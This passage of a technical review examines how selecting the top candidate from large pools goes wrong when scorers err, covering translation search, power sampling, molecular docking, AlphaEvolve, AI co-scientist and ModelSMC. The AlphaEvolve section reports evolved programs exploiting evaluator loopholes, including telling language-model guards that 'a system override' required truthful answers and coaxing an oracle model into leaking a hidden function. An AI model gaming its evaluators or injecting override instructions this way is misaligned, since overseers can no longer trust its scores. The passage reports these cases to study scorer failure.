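The exponentiated errors follow a log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail even though the errors in the scores are light-tailed. About one rival in 900 has its weight multiplied by more than 10,000. Exponentiating the scores affects a weighted average but not which theory ranks first. Averaging still has an advantage when the rivals disagree, because their mistaken predictions may partly cancel. It loses this advantage if the overrated theories share a prediction, as they might if the network consistently overrates theories that contain a certain phrase.

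With larger errors, one theory can get nearly all the weight, as theory D would with an error of 5 nats. In the version with a 100-nat gap and 30-nat errors, the true theory's average weight is a little over half, about equal to its chance of scoring highest.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes a real calculation of this kind. A method for sampling text requires an average over possible continuations, each weighted by a power of its likelihood. The continuations are hundreds of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the terms differ by hundreds of nats, so the most likely continuation effectively determines the average. Sampling more continuations then mostly increases the chance of finding an even larger term.

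### Searching a translation model exhaustively

A language model assigns a probability to any text it could write, so researchers can search for the most probable text. Machine translation was an early and extreme test of this kind of search. Translation models normally use greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step, or beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial translations. Either method can miss the most probable translation.

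*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. Each additional token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a translation can only become less probable as it gets longer. The search starts with the beam search result, explores other translations token by token, and abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a Transformer model trained to translate into German.

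| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exhaustive | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The translation model's most probable output was an empty string for more than half of the sentences, and almost always for sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger model with a better BLEU score still gave the empty string the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. Translations had been good because the search was too weak to find the most probable outputs.

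To see how a competent model can do this, suppose a good translation has 40 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 80%. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. If the model gives an empty output a probability of 1 in 5,000, the empty output ranks higher. A single sample would almost never be empty. A pool of 64 samples contains an empty output 1.3% of the time, but a pool of 10,000 contains one 86% of the time, and it is selected unless the pool also contains a translation more probable than 1 in 5,000.

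Removing empty outputs didn't fix the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most likely ones were still less than half its length. Dividing the log probability by the length restored normal lengths, but exhaustive search then scored 36.4 on a subset of sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exhaustive search reached 37.9. The model's probabilities were therefore useful for comparing translations of the same length but misleading for comparing translations of different lengths.

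The failure also depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "walked" from "walk". The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and greedy search often found the true optimum. Each output is a single word, and each input usually has only one correct output, so the probability isn't spread over many acceptable alternatives.

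A network trained to give the probability of a theory as a piece of text is biased against theories that can be worded in many ways. If a long theory has a thousand equally good wordings, its probability is divided among them, which lowers each wording's log-probability by 6.9 nats, while a short, vague theory with one obvious wording has no such reduction. Estimating the probability of the data given the theory avoids this particular bias, because every theory is then judged on the same data.

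### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

An image model can assign high likelihood to images unlike those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow, which can calculate the exact likelihood of any image, gave high likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, although none were in its training data.

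New photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.464 bits per dimension, and house numbers needed only 2.389. (Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.) Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of house numbers was about 2,300 nats higher on average. Nearly the whole distribution had shifted, so a few odd images can't explain the result. Two other kinds of model showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the effect is strongest when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

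This can happen even when the model is correct. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads. Its log-probability is 16 nats higher than that of any particular sequence with 60 heads, but it will almost certainly not occur, because so many sequences have about 60 heads. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose this explanation for the images. They recommend checking whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high value counts as a warning. This test caught several of the difficult cases.

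In a search over theories, such a test would flag an extreme score as suspect instead of selecting the theory because of it. It would also reject a theory that really is much better than all earlier theories.

### Recent gains from a model's own likelihood

Work since 2024 has found that favoring a language model's more probable answers often improves the quality of its output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) used best-of-N with the model's own log probability as the score. This method beat plain sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy search only for some. Correct answers also tended to have higher log probabilities than incorrect ones.

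Karan and Du (*Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025) used a gentler rule than picking the most likely answer. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and tried to sample from the resulting distribution, a method called power sampling. An answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Nobody can calculate this distribution directly, so their program repeatedly picks a random position in the answer, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its likelihood.

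With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, single-answer accuracy rose substantially:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling at a low temperature, which favors the more probable token at each step, already provided about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH-500. It needs almost no extra computation, whereas power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later versions of power sampling are much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports similar gains with less than a tenth of the delay, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8% on MATH-500 with the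 same model, achieved by rewriting mostly at points where the model was uncertain.

The benefit may not come from the fourth power itself. Talwar and colleagues found that practical samplers never get close to the intended distribution. One sampler keeps 64 partial answers and periodically copies the most promising. Within 64 tokens, its effective number of distinct answers fell to about 8. A simple rule that periodically kept the most probable partial answers gave largely the same gains. When the team trained a model to match the intended distribution much more closely, the extra gains over low-temperature sampling were inconsistent and appeared only where the model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

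Power sampling can also make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined it with majority voting over eight solutions. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The most probable single solution may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose three solutions with probabilities of 20% each lead to the right answer, while one with 30% leads to a wrong answer. The right answer wins the vote by 60 to 30. After raising each probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer wins by 63 to 37.

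### Confidence scores in larger pools

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) tested several ways of turning a model's probabilities into a score. Their preferred measure, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the chosen one. It measures how far these probabilities are from equal, averaged over the whole answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer mathematics questions and selected among up to 64 samples.

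Only self-certainty kept gaining accuracy up to N = 64, while the other measures leveled off or declined after N = 16. Average log probability per token was especially prone to favoring responses that gave no answer, often because the model had repeated itself, stopped early or reasoned endlessly. This resembles the empty translations, although averaging per token favored long responses and summing the log probabilities had favored short ones. The team removed responses without an answer before comparing the measures, so the filter helped even the weaker ones.

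The way a system combines the scores matters as much as the measure. On the MATH benchmark:

| Rule | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Response with the highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |

The second rule lost 14 points as the pool grew, probably because it treats an answer given once the same as an answer given 40 times. Averaging over 40 responses reduces the scoring error, but an answer given once keeps its full error, and a larger pool contains more such answers. The highest average then tends to belong to a rare answer whose score is too high by chance. Voting prevents this by requiring support from many samples.

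### Why modest searches helped and exhaustive ones failed

The old and new experiments differ partly in how much search they used. Modest search helped translation too, since beam search beat greedy search. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that translation quality peaked when the beam kept 10 partial translations, then declined as outputs became too short. The recent reasoning experiments compared dozens of samples or made a limited number of rewrites. None used exhaustive search to find a modern model's most probable answer, so they don't show that this answer is a good one.

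Karan and Du also found that an exponent of 4 worked best and that accuracy stayed fairly stable for any exponent above 2. Talwar and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy may have stayed stable because the number of candidates a sampler compares limits how hard it selects, whatever the target exponent. If so, the stability doesn't show that strong optimization is safe.

The candidates also differ. A model's training data may include a lot of mathematics with many correct solutions, so correct steps tend to be probable, and a pool of 64 samples contains few degenerate outputs. This is consistent with Talwar and colleagues' finding that gains depend on how well the model suits the task. A new scientific theory may have little in common with the training data, so high probability could reflect simplicity or familiar wording, as it did with the house numbers, instead of truth.

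These experiments also scored answers by the probability that the model would write them, which is closer to a prior over theories than to a likelihood of data. Good results on mathematics therefore provide little evidence of how accurately a network can estimate what a theory implies for a table of measurements. In the 10-nat example, which depends on that accuracy, a rival would almost never win in a pool of 1,000 if the standard deviation of the errors fell from 3 nats to 1. A sampler that made the theories sound more probable would not change the odds.

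## Generate-and-test systems in science

Scientists already use programs that generate many candidates, such as geometric constructions, drug molecules, research ideas and simulations of cells, and keep the ones that score highest. Some scorers are short programs that make no mistakes, and others are language models prompted to judge how promising an idea is. The benefit of generating more candidates depends mostly on the scorer.

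### Mathematics with an exact scorer

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting point for further rewrites. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on 67 problems.

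For most of these problems, the language model wrote a search program instead of the object itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and could try millions of objects. The model typically wrote thousands of programs per problem, so the total number of objects compared was far larger.

AlphaEvolve was tried on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in most of them, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. One problem was to fit as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. An earlier team had found a way to place 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had failed to get there after months of attempts. AlphaEvolve found a solution with 112 after a few days, with advice from the team about its likely symmetry.

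Anyone can check all the triangles among 112 points, so the winner's score is its true quality. This means the optimizer's curse doesn't arise, and a larger search can't return a worse answer. A weaker generator mainly makes the search longer. On one problem about functions, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

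Exact verification is harder when a construction has to work for infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in number systems based on a prime p. The evaluator scored each construction on many primes, but this can't prove that it works for all of them. For promising constructions, the team had Google's Deep Think derive a formula for the set's size and a proof, then checked the formula against the computed sizes. In one three-dimensional case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into code that a proof checker could verify. In four and five dimensions, the team checked the proofs by hand.

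A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows why such checks matter. The prompt specified a method that works on a square grid of any size n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve produced a program that was optimal for all of those sizes and inconsistent for others. The scores were correct, but they measured an easier task than the one in the prompt.

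### Loopholes in evaluators

Some of AlphaEvolve's evaluators were approximate, and the search found inputs that they scored incorrectly. In the project's first problem, the language model could freely choose a function, and the evaluator computed a score from numerical estimates of the function's integrals. Such estimates can be wrong. For example, a program that samples a function at 1,000 evenly spaced points misses any spikes between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores.

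Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with steps of equal width, an approach that worked on related problems. When such a function is multiplied by a shifted copy of itself and integrated, the result changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so a program can find its extreme values exactly by checking a finite list of shifts. The restriction excludes many functions, but the evaluator scores the rest correctly.

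The same team also put language models inside two evaluators. In one game, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identifies a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had access to the function. The model was supposed to answer only simple questions, but some phrasings led it to include the function in its reply. The programs that triggered this fastest scored best. Limiting the replies to yes or no prevented this, but many of the answers were wrong.

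The other game was a logic puzzle with three doors, the best of which hid $110. Cheap language models played three guards with different rules about lying. AlphaEvolve soon wrote a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83 on average over the 36 arrangements of guards and doors, because the models couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. Later programs told the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully, and earned the full $110. The evaluator therefore ranked programs that broke the puzzle's rules above a correct solution.

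An evaluator can have a loophole even if it contains no learned model. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that tracks progress in a geometric procedure for removing singular points. In the first few runs, the evaluator accidentally gave candidates a count of the pieces created so far. Some candidates exploited this count, which tracks the passage of time whether or not the geometry is getting simpler. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves mathematicians to design evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics and to supply the arguments that turn finite tests into theorems.

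In several of these cases the loophole was easy to notice because the score was impossible or the winning program was readable. An evaluator that overrates a construction by 0.1% would produce a believable new record, and only a proof or an independent calculation could reveal the error.

### Docking billions of molecules

Drug discovery uses much larger pools of candidates. The largest libraries list billions of molecules that suppliers could make to order. A docking program fits each molecule into a pocket of a protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. The usual scorers are approximate physical formulas rather than learned models, but they still make errors.

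Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, studied how the top-ranked molecules change as a library grows. The best scores improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of library size, partly because larger libraries contain molecules that really do fit the protein better. But larger libraries also contain more of the rare molecules that score well because of an artifact, meaning a flaw in the scoring formula. The kind of artifact varied between proteins, but the researchers expect some artifacts with any protein.

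Suppose, for illustration, that one molecule in 10 million gets an extreme score because of an artifact. A library of 3 million molecules has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A library of 1.7 billion contains about 170, enough to fill the top 100 places if they outscore every real binder. Lyu and colleagues think simple precautions can limit this problem.

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, 2025) compares two screens for molecules that inhibit AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The earlier screen docked 99 million molecules and tested 44 of them in the laboratory. The new one docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that inhibited the enzyme, was about twice as high with the larger library, and the best inhibitors were stronger.

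This is good evidence that artifacts did not yet dominate at 1.7 billion molecules, but weaker evidence that harder selection helps. Keeping the top k of N molecules makes each kept molecule N/k times as likely to be chosen as before, which gives a KL divergence of log(N/k). If both teams had tested only their highest scorers, the divergence would be 14.6 nats for the small library and 13.9 for the large one. Selection would have been slightly weaker in the larger screen because its team tested many more molecules.

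The earlier hit rate is also uncertain. If the true rate is 10%, the rate measured in a batch of 44 has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller batches from their 1,521 results, the hit rates became stable only when batches contained several hundred molecules.

Their hit rate rose steadily as the docking score improved, which is their most useful result for a search over theories. In the terms of the theory section, Q, the average quality at each position in the ranking, was still rising over the range they tested.

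### Learned predictors of molecular properties

A statistical model trained on laboratory results can replace docking. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, trained classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein, then used several algorithms to design molecules with high predicted activity. They also trained control classifiers, some on the same data with a different random seed and some on a separate half of the data. The designed molecules scored much better on the classifier that guided the search than on the controls, which were used in place of laboratory tests.

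Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the problem lay in the classifiers, not the search algorithms. Classifiers trained on different halves of a small dataset already disagreed about real molecules that one of them rated highly. With better-suited classifiers and data splits, the designed molecules scored well on the controls too.

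In the half-quality, half-error model, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.58 on average, but a second scorer of equal accuracy with independent errors would give it only 2.29. The optimizer's curse alone therefore produces a gap between the two scores, even while a larger search is still finding better candidates. A drop in the second scorer's score as the search continues would be a sign that the search had gone too far.

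A control score could still rise because the classifiers share errors, as a proxy and its gold model can. Langevin and colleagues' remedy of making the halves more alike may also make the classifiers' errors more alike.

### Language models as judges of ideas

Most scientific hypotheses can't be scored by a program or formula, so some systems have a language model compare them. Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), generates hypotheses with the Gemini 2.0 model and enters them in a tournament. The same model compares two hypotheses at a time in a simulated debate, and the results give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. The system then builds new hypotheses from the top ones.

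Ratings rose the longer the system ran. The ratings come from the system's own comparisons, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses beat earlier ones in those comparisons. To check whether the ratings track correctness, the team used GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. Laboratories also confirmed some of the system's proposals, including existing drugs that inhibited leukemia cells in culture. But human experts had helped choose what to test, so these successes can't be attributed to the tournament alone.

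Research ideas are harder to judge than exam answers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in natural language processing. Only about 200 per topic (5%) were distinct. A language model then ranked the ideas in a tournament. The best language-model judge tested agreed with expert reviewers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The experts agreed with one another only 56% of the time.

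Expert reviewers rated the selected AI ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same authors, recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, and the AI ideas lost their lead.

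The optimizer's curse probably explains little of this fall. The language model's ranking determined which ideas were chosen, and the human reviewers whose ratings fell had no part in that choice. More likely, the ideas had weaknesses that became apparent only in practice. A scorer that reads proposals would miss them too, and a larger pool would contain more proposals that read well but don't work.

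### Theories tested against later papers

The Allen Institute for AI's Theorizer can be used to compare a language model's confidence in a theory with later evidence. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 2,856 theories about AI and language processing. Most contained one or two laws, such as "A increases B", with a statement of when the law should hold. Some prompts asked for accurate theories and others for novel ones. With both kinds of prompt, the model worked either from memory alone or from up to 100 papers per topic.

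The theories drew on knowledge up to June 2025. To test them, the team had a language model derive predictions from each law, then searched for relevant papers from the following six months. A language model marked each paper as supporting a prediction, contradicting it or providing no evidence. Precision is the share of papers supporting a prediction among those that supported or contradicted it, averaged over predictions and laws. The team also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to each law.

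| Prompt and source | Precision | GPT-4.1's own probability | Laws with relevant later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 88% | 79% | 45% |
| Accurate, from papers | 90% | 83% | 51% |
| Novel, from memory | 34% | 67% | 4% |
| Novel, from papers | 61% | 76% | 16% |

GPT-4.1's probabilities put the four groups in the right order but understated the differences between them, varying by only 16 percentage points while precision varied by 56. The model was slightly underconfident about the accuracy-focused laws and badly overconfident about the novel ones. A search for new theories would draw on the novel groups, where these probabilities are least reliable.

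The 34% figure comes from only 34 laws, but its standard error is at most about 8 points, so chance can't explain the gap from 67%. Selective evidence might explain part of it. Precision covers only laws that somebody tested within six months, and those may not be typical of the other 96%. Positive results may also be more likely to be published, which would raise precision in every group. These are group averages, so they don't show how well the model would rank individual laws within a group.

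Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well models judge single claims. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 and asked six models whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Some descriptions were accurate, and the researchers had altered others to make them false. On advances after each model's training data ended, accuracy was between 45% and 53%, which is no better than guessing and below the 57% that a model would have scored by always answering no.

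The same models did much better when they had to choose which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time and the weakest model 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. This may be partly because the right approach was always among the four. An operator searching for an unknown theory can't assume that the right one is among the candidates. The study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

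In one example, GPT-5.4 rejected a true claim about a new way to strengthen opioid painkillers, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear in time. It accepted a less detailed false claim. The reasoning was sensible, because more detailed claims are usually less probable. But a scorer that relies on this reasoning will favor vague theories over specific ones, even when the specific ones are true.

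If a scorer is no better than guessing at every level of its ranking, Q is flat, and the winner of any pool is only as good as the generator's average theory. A large search with that scorer takes more compute than a small one and returns theories of the same quality. One can't tell from Wu and colleagues' overall accuracy figures whether Q was flat at the very top.

### Simulators scored by an estimated likelihood

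*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, a system that comes close to the search over theories described at the start. A language model generates the theories, and a learned estimator of likelihood scores them. The theories are simulators, programs that imitate a system such as a nerve cell and leave some constants unspecified.

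ModelSMC keeps a population of 50 simulators. In each of 15 rounds, every simulator has a 20% chance of being replaced by a new version, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes after reading the simulator's recent ancestors and comments on their performance. This produces about 150 new simulators in total. To score one, the program runs it between 1,000 and 5,000 times with different constants. From these runs, a network estimates how probable the real observations would be under given constants, and the program averages over the constants to estimate the marginal likelihood. When a few simulators hold most of the weight, the program redraws the population in proportion to the weights.

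Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this method approaches the true posterior as the population grows. The proof assumes exact likelihoods, so it doesn't cover the network's errors. It also assumes that the program corrects for how often the language model proposes each simulator. If feedback makes one type of simulator ten times as common among the proposals, each simulator of that type should get a tenth of the weight. Nobody can compute this correction for a language model, so ModelSMC omits it. As a result, the data count twice, once through the feedback and once through the likelihood.

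The scoring may also contain an error. When the program draws constants from an estimated posterior, it must multiply each likelihood by the prior divided by that posterior. The paper's formula inverts this ratio. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the scores are wrong by amounts that differ between simulators.

To test the selection step alone, the team replaced the language model with a fixed list of 20 statistical models, one of which had generated the data. The true model came to make up about 80% of the population, the most the setup allows, because each round replaces a fifth of the population at random. But the test included only 19 wrong models, and their likelihoods were vanishingly small, so it doesn't show how the method would handle thousands of close rivals, where errors of a few nats determine which model wins.

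In the main experiments, the team compared ModelSMC with two alternatives that produced a similar number of simulators. One was an adapted version of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. The other revised a single simulator about 150 times in a row. The table gives the negative log of the best simulator's estimated likelihood (lower is better), as a median over ten runs.

| Task | Adapted FunSearch | ModelSMC | One simulator, revised repeatedly |
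|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic | −48,794 | −45,835 | −57,028 |
| Nerve cell recordings | 254.6 | 256.0 | 243.3 |
| Potassium regulation in the kidney | Not run | 42.9 | 36.5 |

The simplest method had the best median on all three tasks, but its 90% interval overlapped with ModelSMC's on every task except the kidney one. Wahl and colleagues describe the methods as comparable and consider ModelSMC's main advantage to be its weighted population, which they interpret as a posterior over simulators.

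The nerve cell results make that reading doubtful. The difference between scores of 256.0 and 243.3 is 12.7 nats, or odds of about 330,000 to 1. If the scores were accurate and the priors similar, a simulator at 243.3 would get almost all the weight when compared with one at 256.0. A typical ModelSMC run never found a simulator that good, so its weights describe only the simulators it happened to find. In nine of ten runs, though, the top-ranked family of simulators added a slow potassium current to the standard model of the cell. But 75% of the language model's proposals added that current and no other channel, so the agreement may partly reflect what the model tends to propose.

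Each figure in the table is also probably too optimistic because of the optimizer's curse. In the epidemic task, the scale itself is questionable. Each observation consists of the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people over time, which always add up to the same total. A continuous probability density has no upper limit on data with an exact constraint like this, so some of the 11,000-nat difference between the methods may reflect how narrowly the network concentrated probability around that total.

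The external checks were limited. For the kidney, the team deleted a known hormone mechanism from a published simulator, and ModelSMC proposed mechanisms close to the original. This is encouraging given only 40 measurements, but the language model may have seen the published version in training. The team also compared simulated data with real data, but used the same observations that the search had used to score its candidates. This check was somewhat stronger for the nerve cells, because it compared full voltage traces, while the scorer had used only seven summary numbers.

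### Few systems measure quality at more than one pool size

| System | Candidates | External check | Quality at different pool sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands of programs per problem | Proofs for some results | Equals the score when the evaluator is exact |
| Docking against AmpC | 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules | Laboratory tests | Two library sizes |
| AI co-scientist | Grows during the run | Laboratory tests of a few proposals | Not measured for new hypotheses |
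| Theorizer | 2,856 theories, without selecting the best | Later papers | Not measured |
| ModelSMC | About 150 simulators per run | Mostly the same data as the search | Not measured |

ModelSMC varied the population size on the nerve cell task but kept the total at 150 new simulators. A population of 5 over 150 rounds reached 248.0 and a population of 150 over 5 rounds reached 267.0, with overlapping intervals. This compares many small rounds of revision with a few large ones, and the results were still measured with the scorer, so it can't show whether 1,500 simulators would give a better theory than 150.

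A successful discovery shows that a generator and scorer can produce something good together, but measuring the scorer's contribution requires also testing candidates that it ranked lower. Suppose a laboratory tests a system's top five hypotheses and three succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 15% to 95%, and unless the laboratory also tests hypotheses chosen at random from the same generator, it can't tell whether the generator would have done as well without selection. Published cases are also a selected sample, since a team whose best-scored candidates all fail has less to report.

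Testing candidates from many positions in the ranking is more informative than testing only winners because it measures Q directly. The quantile identity then predicts the winner's average quality for every smaller pool. Liu and colleagues came closest to doing this, with 1,521 molecules. But the top molecules in a library ten times as large would score higher than most of those they tested, and in that range the hit rate could keep rising or artifacts could dominate.

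## Comparisons of selection rules that resist scorer error

Plain best-of-N returns the top-scored candidate even when its score looks suspicious. Researchers have proposed other rules for choosing from the same pool, most of which can choose a lower-scored candidate to limit the damage from scorer errors. In trials, the main benefit of these rules has been to prevent the losses that plain best-of-N shows in large pools. Their best results are usually at most a few points above those of best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

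### Combining several scorers

An ensemble consists of several scorers that differ in their random seeds or training data. The program can rank candidates by their average score, by their lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under the lowest-score rule, a bad theory wins only if every scorer overrates it.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of scorers reduce overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it. Scorers that learn from the same data tend to share some mistakes, and combining their scores can't remove a mistake that they all make.

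In the half-quality, half-error model, if each of k scorers has an error variance of 1 and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average score has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. At N = 1,000, a single scorer selects a theory with a true quality of 2.29 on average, while the best theory in the pool averages 3.24. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises the selected theory's average quality to 2.96. If ρ is 0.5, five scorers raise it only to 2.56, and adding more scorers cannot raise it above 2.65.

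Ensembles also take a lot of resources to train. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), training a good reward model takes about as many resources as training a language model, so organizations typically train just one for each domain.

### Drawing at random in proportion to exp(β × score)

Soft best-of-N uses a single scorer but picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches plain best-of-N. These weights give the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the pool.

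Suppose a pool of 1,000 theories contains one wrong theory with a huge scoring error, 50 good theories that each score 4 and are right 80% of the time, and 949 ordinary theories that each score 0 and are right 10% of the time. Plain best-of-N always returns the wrong theory. The table shows what soft selection does when the wrong theory scores 8, and how the result changes if it scores 12. (The numbers are invented.)

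| β | Returns the overrated theory (score 8) | Returns a right theory (score 8) | Returns a right theory (score 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 28% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 39% | 6% |
| 1 | 45% | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 1% | 0% |

At the best setting, soft selection returns a correct theory almost three times as often as a random choice. But β = 0.8 is close to ideal when the error is 8 and worse than random when it is 12, so an operator would need to know roughly how large the worst error is before choosing β.

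Replacing each score with its rank avoids this problem. Gui and colleagues tested a version that scales ranks from 0 to 1 and draws candidates with probability proportional to exp(β × rank). With β = 50, this rule picks the overrated theory from this pool 5% of the time and a right theory 71% of the time, whether the overrated theory scores 8 or 8 million.

Running plain best-of-N on 50 theories picked at random from the pool also returns a correct theory 71% of the time. Soft selection by rank is very similar to using a smaller N because the highest-ranked of N random draws has density proportional to u^(N−1) at position u, which near the top of the ranking is almost the same as e^(−(N−1)(1−u)), an exponential weight on rank. Soft selection takes more compute, though, because the program must generate and score the whole pool.

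Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues proposed in 2025, is closely related. The program draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of extras with mean μ, then returns the one with the highest score. The winner's position u has density (1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)), which is again nearly exponential at the top. μ is convenient to adjust because, unlike N, it doesn't have to be a whole number.

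With raw scores, the gains in practice have been modest. In the robot experiments, soft selection among 75 actions raised safe completion by 1 to 4 points over plain best-of-75 at the better settings of β. However, no single β was best for every kind of scorer error.

### Using labeled answers to decide when to stop

Khalaf and colleagues also proposed HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing how hard to select. It looks for the point beyond which harder selection stops raising true quality. HedgeTune requires a set of candidates whose true quality the operator already knows.

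Gui and colleagues use labeled answers to cap N. They tested the procedure on the 65 pairs of reward model and task in PPE:

1. Split the prompts into two halves with the same mix of generators.
2. On the first half, check whether the four highest-scoring answers are right less often than the average answer.
3. If they are, choose whichever N from 1 to 32 gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep N = 32, the full pool.
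4. Measure the result on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Compared with always using N = 32, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Soft selection by rank, with β chosen on the first half, raised it by 0.68 points (−0.03 to 1.56). In the six pairs where high scores went to wrong programs, each method gained about 9.2 points. These similar gains are consistent with soft selection by rank being nearly the same as using a smaller N.

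Most of those 9.2 points come from avoiding harmful selection, because the cap switched selection off in four of the six pairs. A cap like this is useful for finding a scorer that shouldn't be ranking candidates at all, but it can't improve that scorer.

### Pessimism and coverage

Other rules limit how much the scorer's errors can matter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure scorer quality by ε², the mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs. To see what this implies after selection, let w be the probability that a rule returns an output divided by the probability that the generator writes it. The average overestimate after selection equals the generator's average of w × error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

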